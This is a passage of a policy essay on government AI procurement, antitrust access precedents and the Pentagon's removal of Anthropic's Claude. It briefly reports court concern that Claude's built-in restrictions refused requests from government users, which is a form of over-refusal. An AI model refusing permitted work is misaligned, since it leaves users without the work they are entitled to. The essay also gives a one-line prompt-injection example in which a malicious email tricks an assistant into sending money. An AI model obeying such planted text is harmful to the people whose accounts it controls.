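Will (2026) reports in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that OpenAI also dropped its access fee and asks for no spending commitment. Wilkinson (2026) describes similar terms for Anthropic's Claude, with no minimum purchase, in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Will (2026) reports Google's second extension in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

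The low prices did not cover everything an agency might need. A flat fee suits a chat assistant that staff use directly, but suppliers normally charge for each token (a word or part of a word) when an agency's own software sends requests to a model. The assistant's $1 price is therefore a poor guide to what that software would cost to run. Google's 47-cent price also excluded its cloud services, which agencies could buy at 20% off the list price. Edwards adds that federal workers have to spend time correcting the AI's mistakes.

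Under per-token pricing, an agency that used to pay a dollar could owe $1.2 million a year. That figure assumes 10,000 employees who each use $20 worth of tokens a month at list price, and a 50% discount. Wilkinson cites a warning from the analyst firm Gartner that such costs are also hard to predict.

GSA says OneGov has saved nearly $1.7 billion. AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees account for $1.4 billion of that, or about $400 per employee. If GSA measures savings against list prices, its figures include purchases that many agencies would never have made at full price.

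General Electric's fixed-price reactors were also cheap at first, but a utility that bought one was committed for decades, whereas an agency can stop using ChatGPT next month. The renewals alone can't show whether agencies feel stuck, since they may have stayed because leaving would be expensive or because they like the tools. Greenstein had the same problem with repeat orders for mainframes.

GSA has also kept some bargaining power. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) lists most-favored pricing protections, a duty to give GSA data on usage and savings, and a review after one year. GSA has invited other AI companies to make offers. But agencies can still buy outside this competition, and the Department of Health and Human Services has made a sole-source award to Anthropic.

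GSA has tried to write its own safety terms instead of adopting a supplier's. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to parts of a proposed contract clause, including its "unbiased AI principles" and its possible exclusion of open-source AI. Such a clause could hold all suppliers to one set of terms that none of them wrote. But if it excluded open-source models, it would protect the companies that already sell closed ones.

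### Moving the prompts and moving the tests

Language models are arguably easier to replace than mainframes. Much of what an agency writes for a model is ordinary text, such as instructions and examples, which it can reuse with another model. AI can also do a lot of the conversion work that made leaving a mainframe vendor expensive. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) describes coding agents that can modernize old code, write tests and fix the failures they find.

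Klotz doesn't conclude that lock-in will disappear. An organization that builds its own software with AI owns the code but still depends on an outside company for the AI. Established software vendors can use AI too, and may make their products harder to leave by tailoring them to each customer's work. These arguments rest on economic theory rather than measurements of how often customers switch.

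Switching is also difficult because the same prompt can produce different behavior in another model. The health service could move its triage instructions in an afternoon, but it would then have to check that people having heart attacks don't get advice from the new model to rest at home. To be 95% confident that fatal mistakes occur in fewer than one case in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 test cases with no fatal mistakes. Switching may therefore cost a careful buyer more than a careless one. A shared set of test cases would reduce this cost for every hospital and make it easier to judge a rival's safety design.

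Agencies could avoid some of the problem by using several models from the start. OneGov makes three suppliers' models available cheaply, and OpenAI says that more than a million government employees already have access to ChatGPT. Neither fact shows how many agencies use more than one supplier or could move their work from one to another. The military's removal of Claude from its systems is a more direct test of whether work can be moved, but that change was forced. If GSA collected comparable usage data from every OneGov supplier and published it by agency, researchers could at least see how many agencies use several models.

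### Counting suppliers but not safeguards

Greenstein's inventories list the manufacturer of each computer. The data from Beraja and colleagues record whom each program was for and what it did. Neither dataset records how a system failed, who could stop it or what it was forbidden to do, so neither study can show whether a safety design lasted.

A study like Greenstein's would count Utah as staying with its vendor if the state kept Doctronic but reduced physicians' checks, and would count a health service as switching if it changed triage companies but kept nurse approval.

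To measure whether safeguards survive, researchers would need a description of them at each purchase and renewal. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks AI vendors to complete a fact sheet with 23 open-ended questions about a system's design, data and testing. More than 300 public bodies use it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 completed fact sheets and interviews with 19 people who wrote or used them. It reports that the answers often lacked the detail on design and evaluation that public buyers need, partly because vendors treated the form as marketing or worried about legal risk and competitors.

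The Coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete, not whether it is accurate. A vendor could therefore remove a safeguard between contracts without the change appearing in the fact sheets. Researchers would learn more from the contracts if agencies published the safety terms and recorded each change. Utah's written agreements with its prescription companies make this possible.

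## Court disputes over access and over safety as a reason to exclude rivals

A new triage company needs more than a willing hospital. Its software has to read patients' records and send requests to the ambulance dispatcher, and the first supplier may control both connections. If that supplier refuses to share them, the newcomer can sue or complain to a regulator. The supplier may reply that connecting a rival's product would be dangerous. AT&T made this argument about telephones for decades, and Google makes it now about AI assistants. (The litigation between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a different matter, because there the buyer excluded the supplier.)

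### Bridges, power lines and long-distance calls

American companies can usually choose whom they deal with, a right the US Department of Justice traces to a 1919 Supreme Court decision. The essential facilities doctrine makes an exception when a dominant firm controls something its rivals need and cannot reasonably duplicate. Lower courts built the doctrine from older cases, starting with *Terminal Railroad* (1912). In that case, a group of railroads had acquired the bridges, the ferry and the terminal yards at St. Louis, so no other railroad could cross the Mississippi there without using the group's property. The Supreme Court ordered the group to admit other railroads on equal terms and to let nonmembers use the crossings for a reasonable charge.

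In *Otter Tail* (1973), several towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas wanted to run their own electricity networks instead of buying from the Otter Tail Power Company. The company refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry other producers' power over its lines. The company lost the case, partly because the courts found no engineering reason for the refusal.

MCI wanted to sell long-distance calls and could reach its customers only through AT&T's local lines. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), a federal appeals court listed four things a rival must prove:

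1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. The rival cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the rival the use of it.
4. Providing it is feasible.

A safety argument falls under the fourth item, since sharing is hardly feasible if it would damage the facility. AT&T could not give the court a good technical reason for its refusals, but MCI still waited more than a decade for its money. It sued in 1974 and won a jury award in 1980 that came to $1.8 billion after tripling. The appeals court ordered a new trial on damages, and in 1985 a second jury's award came to about $113 million.

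The US Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) made antitrust cases over access much harder to win. A 1996 law required local telephone companies to share their networks with competitors. In late 1999, competitors complained that Verizon was leaving many of their customers' orders unfilled, and regulators made Verizon pay $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to the competitors. A law firm that was a customer of one of these competitors also sued Verizon under antitrust law and lost.

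The justices wrote that they had never recognized the essential facilities doctrine and saw no need to recognize or repudiate it. They added that the doctrine has no purpose where a regulator can already compel sharing. They also doubted that judges could do a regulator's work, because a judge who orders sharing has to set the price and terms and then supervise repeated technical disputes.

The US Supreme Court also explained why the older cases did not support the claim against Verizon. Otter Tail had refused some customers a service that it already sold to others, while nobody could lease the pieces of Verizon's network until the 1996 law created a market for them. In the St. Louis case, a group of companies had acted together, so ordering the group to let outsiders in was enough. By this reasoning, a platform owner that has never opened its interface to anyone, and so has done the most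 to keep out other safety designs, is in a stronger legal position than one that opens it and later shuts out a rival.

### Europe's lower bar for open platforms

European law began with a strict test too. In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use the nationwide home-delivery service of a much larger publisher. The EU's Court of Justice held that refusing would be an abuse only if the service was indispensable, the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the smaller paper, and the refusal had no objective justification. The smaller paper could use the post, shops and kiosks, so it did not meet the test.

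In *Microsoft* (2007), nine years after a complaint by Sun Microsystems, an EU court upheld an order for Microsoft to disclose how Windows computers communicate with office servers, so that other companies' servers could work with them. After the ruling, the developers of Samba, a free server program, obtained the documentation for a one-time fee of €10,000. They could design the program's internals however they liked, but it still had to follow Microsoft's own protocols to work with Windows computers.

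The EU Court of Justice relaxed the *Bronner* test in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025). In 2018 the Italian energy company Enel launched JuicePass, an app that finds and reserves charging stations for electric cars. Enel asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which displays phone apps on a car's screen. Google replied that only media and messaging apps were compatible, because it had no template (a ready-made format for a type of app) for anything else. It later also cited security and the need to ration its engineers' time. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

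The CJEU held that a dominant company may have to give a rival access to its platform even if the rival could do business without it. This applies if the company built the platform partly for outsiders and access would make the rival's app more attractive to consumers. The company may refuse if no template exists and creating one would be technically impossible or would compromise the platform's security or integrity. Otherwise, it must build the template within a reasonable time and may charge an appropriate price.

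The obstacle in this case was temporary. Skadden's *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (2025) notes that Google released a trial version of a template for charging apps during the Italian investigation.

An older case deals with a different safety argument, that a rival's product endangers its users. Hilti made nail guns and tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails in them, claiming those nails were unsafe. In 1991 an EU court ruled that it was "clearly not the task" of a dominant company to remove products it considers dangerous. Britain had product safety laws and officials to enforce them, and Hilti had never asked those officials to act.

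### Foreign attachments on the telephone network

AT&T's long fight over telephone equipment is the closest precedent for a state-favored supplier that uses safety to keep rivals out. Through most of the twentieth century, American governments let AT&T run most of the telephone network as a regulated monopoly. Its terms of service, filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), forbade customers to attach anything the telephone company had not supplied. AT&T argued that the network worked as one system, and that a faulty device in one house could disrupt other people's calls or injure a repair worker.

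The Hush-A-Phone was a cup with no electrical parts that snapped onto a telephone mouthpiece so that other people in the room could not overhear. Its maker complained to the FCC in 1948 after AT&T had warned customers and shops against it. The FCC did not decide until 1955, when it sided with AT&T because the cup made the speaker's voice quieter and less clear at the other end.

In 1956 a federal appeals court overturned the decision. The judges pointed out that a customer could get the same muffled sound by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece. They held that customers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". A muffled voice affected only the two people on the call, who could decide whether to accept it. AT&T rewrote its terms to allow harmless attachments of this sort but kept the ban on connecting other equipment to the network.

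Thomas Carter sold the Carterfone, a device that linked a two-way radio to the telephone and was useful to people far from a phone line, such as oil workers. The user put an ordinary handset into a cradle, and sound passed through the air between the handset and the radio, with no wire connecting them. AT&T told customers that the Carterfone was forbidden. Carter brought an antitrust suit, and the court referred the technical question to the FCC.

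In 1968 the FCC ruled that the ban was unreasonable and always had been, because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. It also said telephone companies could still keep out devices that did real harm and set reasonable standards for the rest.

AT&T responded with its own standard. From 1969, customers could connect other companies' equipment only through a protective device, which the telephone company supplied and installed for a monthly charge. AT&T's own telephones did not need the device, so a rival's product cost more to use and customers had to wait for an AT&T installer to connect it, however well it was built. The FCC let the new terms take effect without formally approving them.

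In 1970 a National Academy of Sciences panel agreed with AT&T that uncontrolled connection could harm the network, and described four ways this could happen. But the panel judged that the network could be protected by either the protective box or a set of technical standards with a program to certify that equipment met them.

The FCC chose standards in 1975, in Part 68 of its rules. Any manufacturer could test a product against published limits, register it and sell it with a standard plug. The limits also applied to the telephone companies' equipment.

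| Danger | What Part 68 limited |
|---|---|
| High voltages reaching repair workers | Voltage at the plug, even after someone drops the device or a power surge hits it |
| Loud signals spilling into other people's calls | Signal power |
| Electrical imbalance causing noise on neighboring lines | Difference between the line's two wires |
| False signals to the exchange, for instance hiding an answered call from the billing equipment | Current that the device may draw when idle or just after answering |

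Even customers could apply some of the limits. Each device carried a number showing how much ringing current it needed, with an ordinary telephone counting as 1. A typical line could ring devices whose numbers totaled about 5, so a household could add up the numbers before buying another device.

Telephone companies and state regulators fought the program in court until 1977, when the Supreme Court declined to hear their challenge. Customers then plugged in millions of telephones, answering machines and modems without AT&T's box, and the network damage AT&T had predicted did not occur. In 1981 a jury found that AT&T had used the box to keep a competitor, Litton, out of the market. An appeals court upheld the award, which was about $277 million after tripling.

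The outcome shows that AT&T did not need to own or supply the protection. It doesn't show that AT&T was wrong about the harm from uncontrolled connection, because nobody tried that, and Part 68 may have prevented the harm.

Customers' equipment did cause at least one serious problem, and equipment that met every electrical limit could still cause it. By the late 1980s, companies were using automatic dialers to play recorded sales messages, and some dialers held the line after the person had hung up, which could block an emergency call. Congress restricted automatic dialers in 1991, and the FCC required machines playing recorded messages to release the line within five seconds.

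By the lock-in test, AT&T lost its equipment monopoly and a different safety design replaced its own, but this took 29 years from the Hush-A-Phone complaint. The new design seems to have protected the network at least as well as the old one, and it let in products that AT&T was in no hurry to build. The courts opened the way in 1956 by rejecting a bad argument, but engineers and regulators then needed most of the 1970s to write the replacement.

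### Competitors on the safety committee

Published standards can also exclude rivals if competitors control how committees write or interpret them. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler safety code that nearly every American state had written into law. The code required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water in a boiler gets too low. McDonnell & Miller had led the market in these devices for decades when a small company, Hydrolevel, began selling one with a short time delay. In 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller.

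A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the chairman planned a letter asking whether a cutoff with a time delay was acceptable. The chairman then wrote ASME's answer, warning that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay but leaving out that an installer could avoid this by placing the device a little higher. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the answer to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the safety code.

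Hydrolevel sued, but it had gone out of business by the time the Supreme Court ruled in *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982). The Court held ASME itself liable, although the society had neither approved the scheme nor profited from it. The justices reasoned that ASME was in the best position to stop people from misusing its name.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, a private association's standard that many states and cities adopt as law. Builders normally ran electric wires through steel pipe. Indian Head made plastic pipe and proposed that the 1981 code allow it. Steel producers objected that burning plastic gives off toxic fumes, a serious question that the association's expert panels could consider. The panels approved the proposal, which then needed only a majority vote at the annual meeting. The steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association,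 attend and vote against it, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

The steel producers argued that they were only trying to influence future laws, which antitrust law generally permits. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because members with a financial interest had decided the private association's vote. A jury had awarded Indian Head $3.8 million in damages, before tripling.

In both cases, the judges examined how competitors had used the committee, not whether the excluded product was safe. They ordered payment for lost business but did not rewrite the boiler code or add plastic pipe to the electrical code. This was probably wise, since jurors may be able to tell that a meeting was packed but know nothing about toxic fumes. But it means a company can win its case and still have to persuade the same committee to change the standard.

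A safeguard can exclude rivals or regulators and still work. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that AI companies use privacy and safety techniques partly to shape the rules they will face. Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques are ineffective. In one of their examples, Google responded to a draft of the EU's AI Act by urging more use of technologies that protect privacy, and noted that these would make it hard to give officials direct access to datasets. A triage system that hides patients' records from everyone might benefit patients, but it would also make its mistakes hard for outsiders to check.

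### Health records, Android and WhatsApp

Epic sells electronic health records to many of America's largest hospitals. The government helped create this market in the 2010s by paying hospitals and doctors more than $35 billion to adopt certified electronic records. The payments favored any company with a certified product, not Epic alone. Epic now also sells AI tools that run on its records, so access to those records matters to competing AI companies.

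Particle Health, which collects patients' records for other health companies, sued Epic in September 2024. It alleges that Epic cut off some of Particle's customers to protect a competing product for insurers. Epic said it was protecting privacy because it believed some of those customers were obtaining records for purposes other than treatment. In September 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed some of the claims and let the main monopolization claims proceed. CureIS, a software company, sued Epic in May 2025, alleging that Epic had pressed hospitals to stop using CureIS's products.

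Texas then sued Epic too, and Landi (2025), in *Texas AG's lawsuit alleges Epic monopolizes EHR market*, reports that the state's attorney general accuses the company of monopolizing the market for health records and restricting parents' access to their children's data. All these suits concern access to data, and no plaintiff asks a judge to decide which safeguards a hospital's AI should have.

Epic must also follow a federal law against "information blocking", which bars developers of certified health-record software from unreasonably interfering with access to patients' data. The rules allow exceptions to prevent harm and to protect privacy or security, but only if the restriction is no broader than necessary. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Epic can cite the Verizon decision to argue that courts should leave such disputes to the regulators, but the strength of that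 argument depends on whether the regulators use their powers.

European regulators have acted sooner. Under the Digital Markets Act, which sets duties for the largest digital platforms, Google must let other companies' services use the same Android features that its own services use. On July 16, 2026, the Commission specified how this applies to AI assistants. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the decision covers 11 features, including voice activation, reading what is on the screen and operating other apps. Google must make most of the changes by August 1, 2027, but has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

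Google objected on safety grounds, warning that giving outside apps such deep permissions would bypass hardware safeguards and risk a security catastrophe (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). The danger is real, because a malicious message could trick an assistant that reads a user's email and operates a banking app into sending money.

The European Commission partly gave way by letting Google require rival assistants to meet privacy, security and integrity standards for five of the most sensitive features. Google must publish the final terms by May 1, 2027, and complete each assessment within four weeks. The Commission says that independent bodies will certify products alongside Google, and that Google may not attach further commercial conditions.

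Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticizes this arrangement because Google will define many of the standards, approve the independent certifiers and choose the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious harm to users. The five features are largely the ones that let an assistant understand what the user is doing and act on it, so a rival without certification would be much less useful than Google's Gemini. In an earlier decision, the Commission refused to let Apple decide which companies deserved access. *Keeping the Gate* suggests that the Commission most likely changed its approach because it considers AI agents riskier than the connected devices in the Apple case.

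The Android program compares poorly with Part 68. A laboratory could measure whether a telephone's signal was too strong, and AT&T could not dispute the reading. Google may require an assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", but two competent testers could disagree about whether it is. The Commission is only partly at fault, because there is no agreed way to measure that kind of risk. As long as testing depends on judgment, it matters much more who does it, and here a competitor does most of the judging.

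The Commission also ordered Google to start sharing anonymized search data in January 2027 with other search services, including AI chatbots that search the web. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), Google may first assess whether sharing with a particular company poses serious security or data protection risks, so here too it can check rivals on safety grounds.

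Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google challenged both orders at the EU's General Court, arguing that they weaken privacy and create security risks. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reported the data-sharing appeal on September 29. Orders of this kind stay in force during an appeal unless a judge suspends them.

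The WhatsApp dispute moved faster because the Commission used an emergency power. Meta's new business terms for WhatsApp had shut out other companies' AI assistants but not its own, and Meta then offered to readmit them for a fee. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, reports that on June 9 the Commission ordered Meta to restore access while it investigates. The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, and ignoring it could cost Meta up to 10% of its annual revenue. Meta said it would appeal and complained that some of the world's largest companies would get a paid product for free.

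Meta also argued that technical pressures justified keeping rivals out, that rivals did not need WhatsApp, and that the fee restored meaningful access. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected all three arguments. The interim order is not a final finding that Meta broke the law, but it means rivals don't have to wait nine years, as Sun did, to learn whether they can compete.

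Neither Google nor Meta owes its position to a government contract or licence, so these disputes are better evidence about access rules than about state favor.

### A triage company without a connection

Suppose a state health department has given the first triage company a five-year contract to run a shared platform. All 80 hospitals in the state send patients' records through it, and the ambulance dispatcher accepts requests only from it. The company's design relies on nurse approval, while a newcomer's design instead has a doctor phone every patient over 60. The newcomer asks to use the platform's interface, and the first company refuses because it considers that design unsafe.

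In the United States, the newcomer could probably show that the first company controls the platform and has denied access. It would also have to show that it can't reasonably build its own. If separate connections cost $500,000 per hospital, it would spend $40 million, and if it expected to earn $5 million a year from them, it would recover only $25 million before the contract ended. The newcomer could more easily show that giving it access is feasible if the platform already carried another company's software without trouble.

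The Verizon decision could still defeat the claim. If the first company has never opened its interface to anyone, its case resembles Verizon's more than Otter Tail's. If the health department can order the company to share, a judge may send the newcomer to the department. State favor can also protect the company, because antitrust law does not generally apply to a state's own decisions, and a private company can share this immunity if the state has clearly chosen to restrict competition and actively supervises the result. So the more openly a state has granted an exclusive position, the harder it may be for a rival to challenge it. The newcomer might do better under the rules on information blocking if the platform is certified health software, but those rules would only give it patients' records, not a way to send an ambulance.

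In the EU, the result would depend on why the first company built the platform. If it built the platform only for its own triage system, the newcomer would have to meet the strict *Bronner* test, which requires access to be indispensable, though access to the only route to the dispatcher might well be. If it intended outside developers to use the platform, the newcomer would need to show much less. The Digital Markets Act wouldn't apply, because it covers only the very large platforms that the Commission has designated.

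The first company could then defend itself by showing that a connection would endanger the platform, for example by exposing records or flooding the dispatcher with false requests. But after *Hilti*, it would have a hard time arguing that it should decide whether doctors' phone calls protect patients as well as nurses do. It could take its concerns to the medical device regulator, whose job is to judge the evidence.

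If the newcomer won an order for equal access, it would get the same interface as the first company. That interface rejects any "rest at home" verdict without a nurse's identification number, because its designers assumed there would always be a nurse. The newcomer could hire nurses and copy the design it was trying to replace, or go back to court for a different interface. An EU court might help, since the CJEU requires a platform's owner to take the newcomer's needs into account when building a template. But an order against the first company would not change contracts, insurance policies or clinical rules based on the same assumption.

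A court can give a rival access, and sometimes damages, much more readily than it can set a different safety standard. It can strike down a safety rule that has no good reason behind it, as one did in the Hush-A-Phone case. But if the danger is real, someone has to work out what else would protect people equally well, and a judge with two expert witnesses is poorly placed to do that.

The health department could do this work before it signs the first contract. It could limit how any connected system affects the network, for example by capping the ambulance requests it sends per minute, and set a maximum rate of missed heart attacks on a shared set of test cases. Either design could then qualify, and an independent laboratory could run the tests. As with the automatic dialers, the first limits would not prevent every harm, so the department would also need the power to amend them.

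## Military networks: the first AI model approved, its limits on use, and the platform around it

The US military is one of the few buyers powerful enough to set its own safety terms and make suppliers accept them. In 2026 it forced out Anthropic, which had refused its terms. Anthropic's Claude had been the first frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models) on American classified networks, but the Pentagon had stopped using it by early October.

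Greenstein could not fully tell from mainframe purchases whether repeat customers were stuck or satisfied. Many of Claude's military users liked it but had to stop using it, so the time and trouble this took them are a better measure of how hard it is to switch.

### Two limits on paper

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret clearance for its facilities. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into more of its work.

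The commercial version of Claude has three layers of safeguards. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, separate software detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and customers agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov had only part of these safeguards. Its monitoring software gave each prompt a risk score but could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Its usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

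No software enforced these two bans, and the court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not read the military's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model once it was running on military systems. If an officer had asked Claude to track thousands of Americans, the model might have refused because of its training, but Anthropic probably wouldn't have known about the request either way.

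### From a contract dispute to a removal order

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's new platform for AI tools on unclassified networks. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand a general policy. In a memo, he gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Tillipman, 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law, thinks this requirement covers technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

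On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation that Congress created so the military could shut out suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential to the military rather than a danger to it, and use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply it without the bans.

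Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until about September 1, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks.

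On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that they were "very close here", but the two sides never reached a deal.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability. Voters choose the president, Congress passes laws on surveillance and war, and courts can enforce those laws. A company that adds its own limits is making decisions nobody elected it to make, and a soldier could run into one of those limits during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also feared that Anthropic could quietly change how the next version behaved. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces operational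 uncertainty when a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

Anthropic defended its limits mainly as a judgment about its own product. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very serious. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows things that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

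Each side could therefore walk away, and neither denied this. The harder disagreement is about what should happen where the law is out of date. If the law already prevents mass surveillance, Anthropic's ban makes little difference to the Pentagon or the public. If it doesn't, the ban may matter a great deal, but the protection then depends on one company's policy and lasts only while the government keeps buying from that company. Tillipman thinks Congress and the courts should settle such questions because the purchasing system wasn't designed to. That seems right in the long run, but suppliers still have to decide what to sign before Congress acts.

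### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the designation under the older law was illegal. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticizing them in public, and had given the company no chance to respond before the designation. The government first claimed that Anthropic might have a back door into the military's models. By the time of the ruling, it had backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands, so its only remaining reason was that officials no longer trusted the company.

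On September 25, the D.C. Circuit appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on supply chain security. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. In the majority's view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favored more regulation of AI. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had harshly criticized Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

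The appeals judges pointed out that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Lin discussed one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. She found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic handled it. The same refusal could do far more damage in combat than in a health agency.

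But the two contractual bans could not have shut anything down, because refusals come from a model's training or from filters around it. Other suppliers' models can refuse requests too, so the majority's concern is a good reason to test every model for unwanted refusals before using it in an operation, and a weaker reason to exclude one company. The Pentagon replies that tests can't reveal everything about a model, so it also has to trust whoever trains the next version.

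On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

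Neither lawsuit was likely to put Claude back on military networks. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures in March but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, and she repeated in August that it could choose any AI vendor. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. A week after the August ruling, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the blacklist still stood. The lawsuits matter more for other companies, because they will help decide how heavily the government can punish a supplier that rejects its terms.

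### Seven months to leave

In March, people who worked with the Pentagon expected the removal to be slow. Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, estimated in Air Force Times that accrediting a replacement system, which means getting the government's formal permission to run it on a particular network, could take 12 to 18 months. Maven, Palantir's platform for analyzing intelligence and helping the military choose targets, would also need work because it used prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code.

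Some users resisted the replacement. A Pentagon technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" it because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the two sides would settle. Others complied and lost time. One official said staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in tools such as Microsoft Excel.

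Michael told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved to other models by September 10. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that the work on Maven had moved "months ago". In early October, Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carried a BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) adds that the removal ran late because several systems contained Claude.

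The whole process therefore took about seven months, roughly five weeks longer than the Pentagon had allowed but well under the 12-month estimate. By comparison, some police forces are still replacing TETRA's weak cipher after 31 years.

Several things probably made the switch to OpenAI's model faster than expected. Saunders was estimating the time to replace a whole system, but Maven stayed in place while Palantir changed the model inside it. The military also had practice at changing models. Each new version of Claude is a separately trained model that replaces the old one, so the Pentagon and its cloud providers already tested each version before using it. Switching to OpenAI's model may have been more like another upgrade than installing a new system. The Pentagon also controlled the approvals for the change it wanted, whereas a hospital that wants a new triage system can't make its regulator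 move faster.

A quick change may be unsafe, because approvals take time partly so that testers can find faults. The number of months also doesn't show how much work people lost during the switch or whether the new models are as good. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster. In March, an IT contractor had called Claude the best and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Michael had good reason to present the change as a success, and the contractor was judging models that were half a year older.

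One official told Vincent that four hours of work on government systems could take 20 minutes with Claude at home. That difference reflects the platform's restrictions as well as the choice of model, because GenAI.mil did not let the official build agents or connect AI to an inbox.

The removal may not have been complete either. Judge Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model around April, after the designation. Civilian agencies reversed course more openly. Many had blocked Claude within a week of the president's order, but GSA later renewed its government-wide deal with Anthropic.

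### What the replacements agreed to

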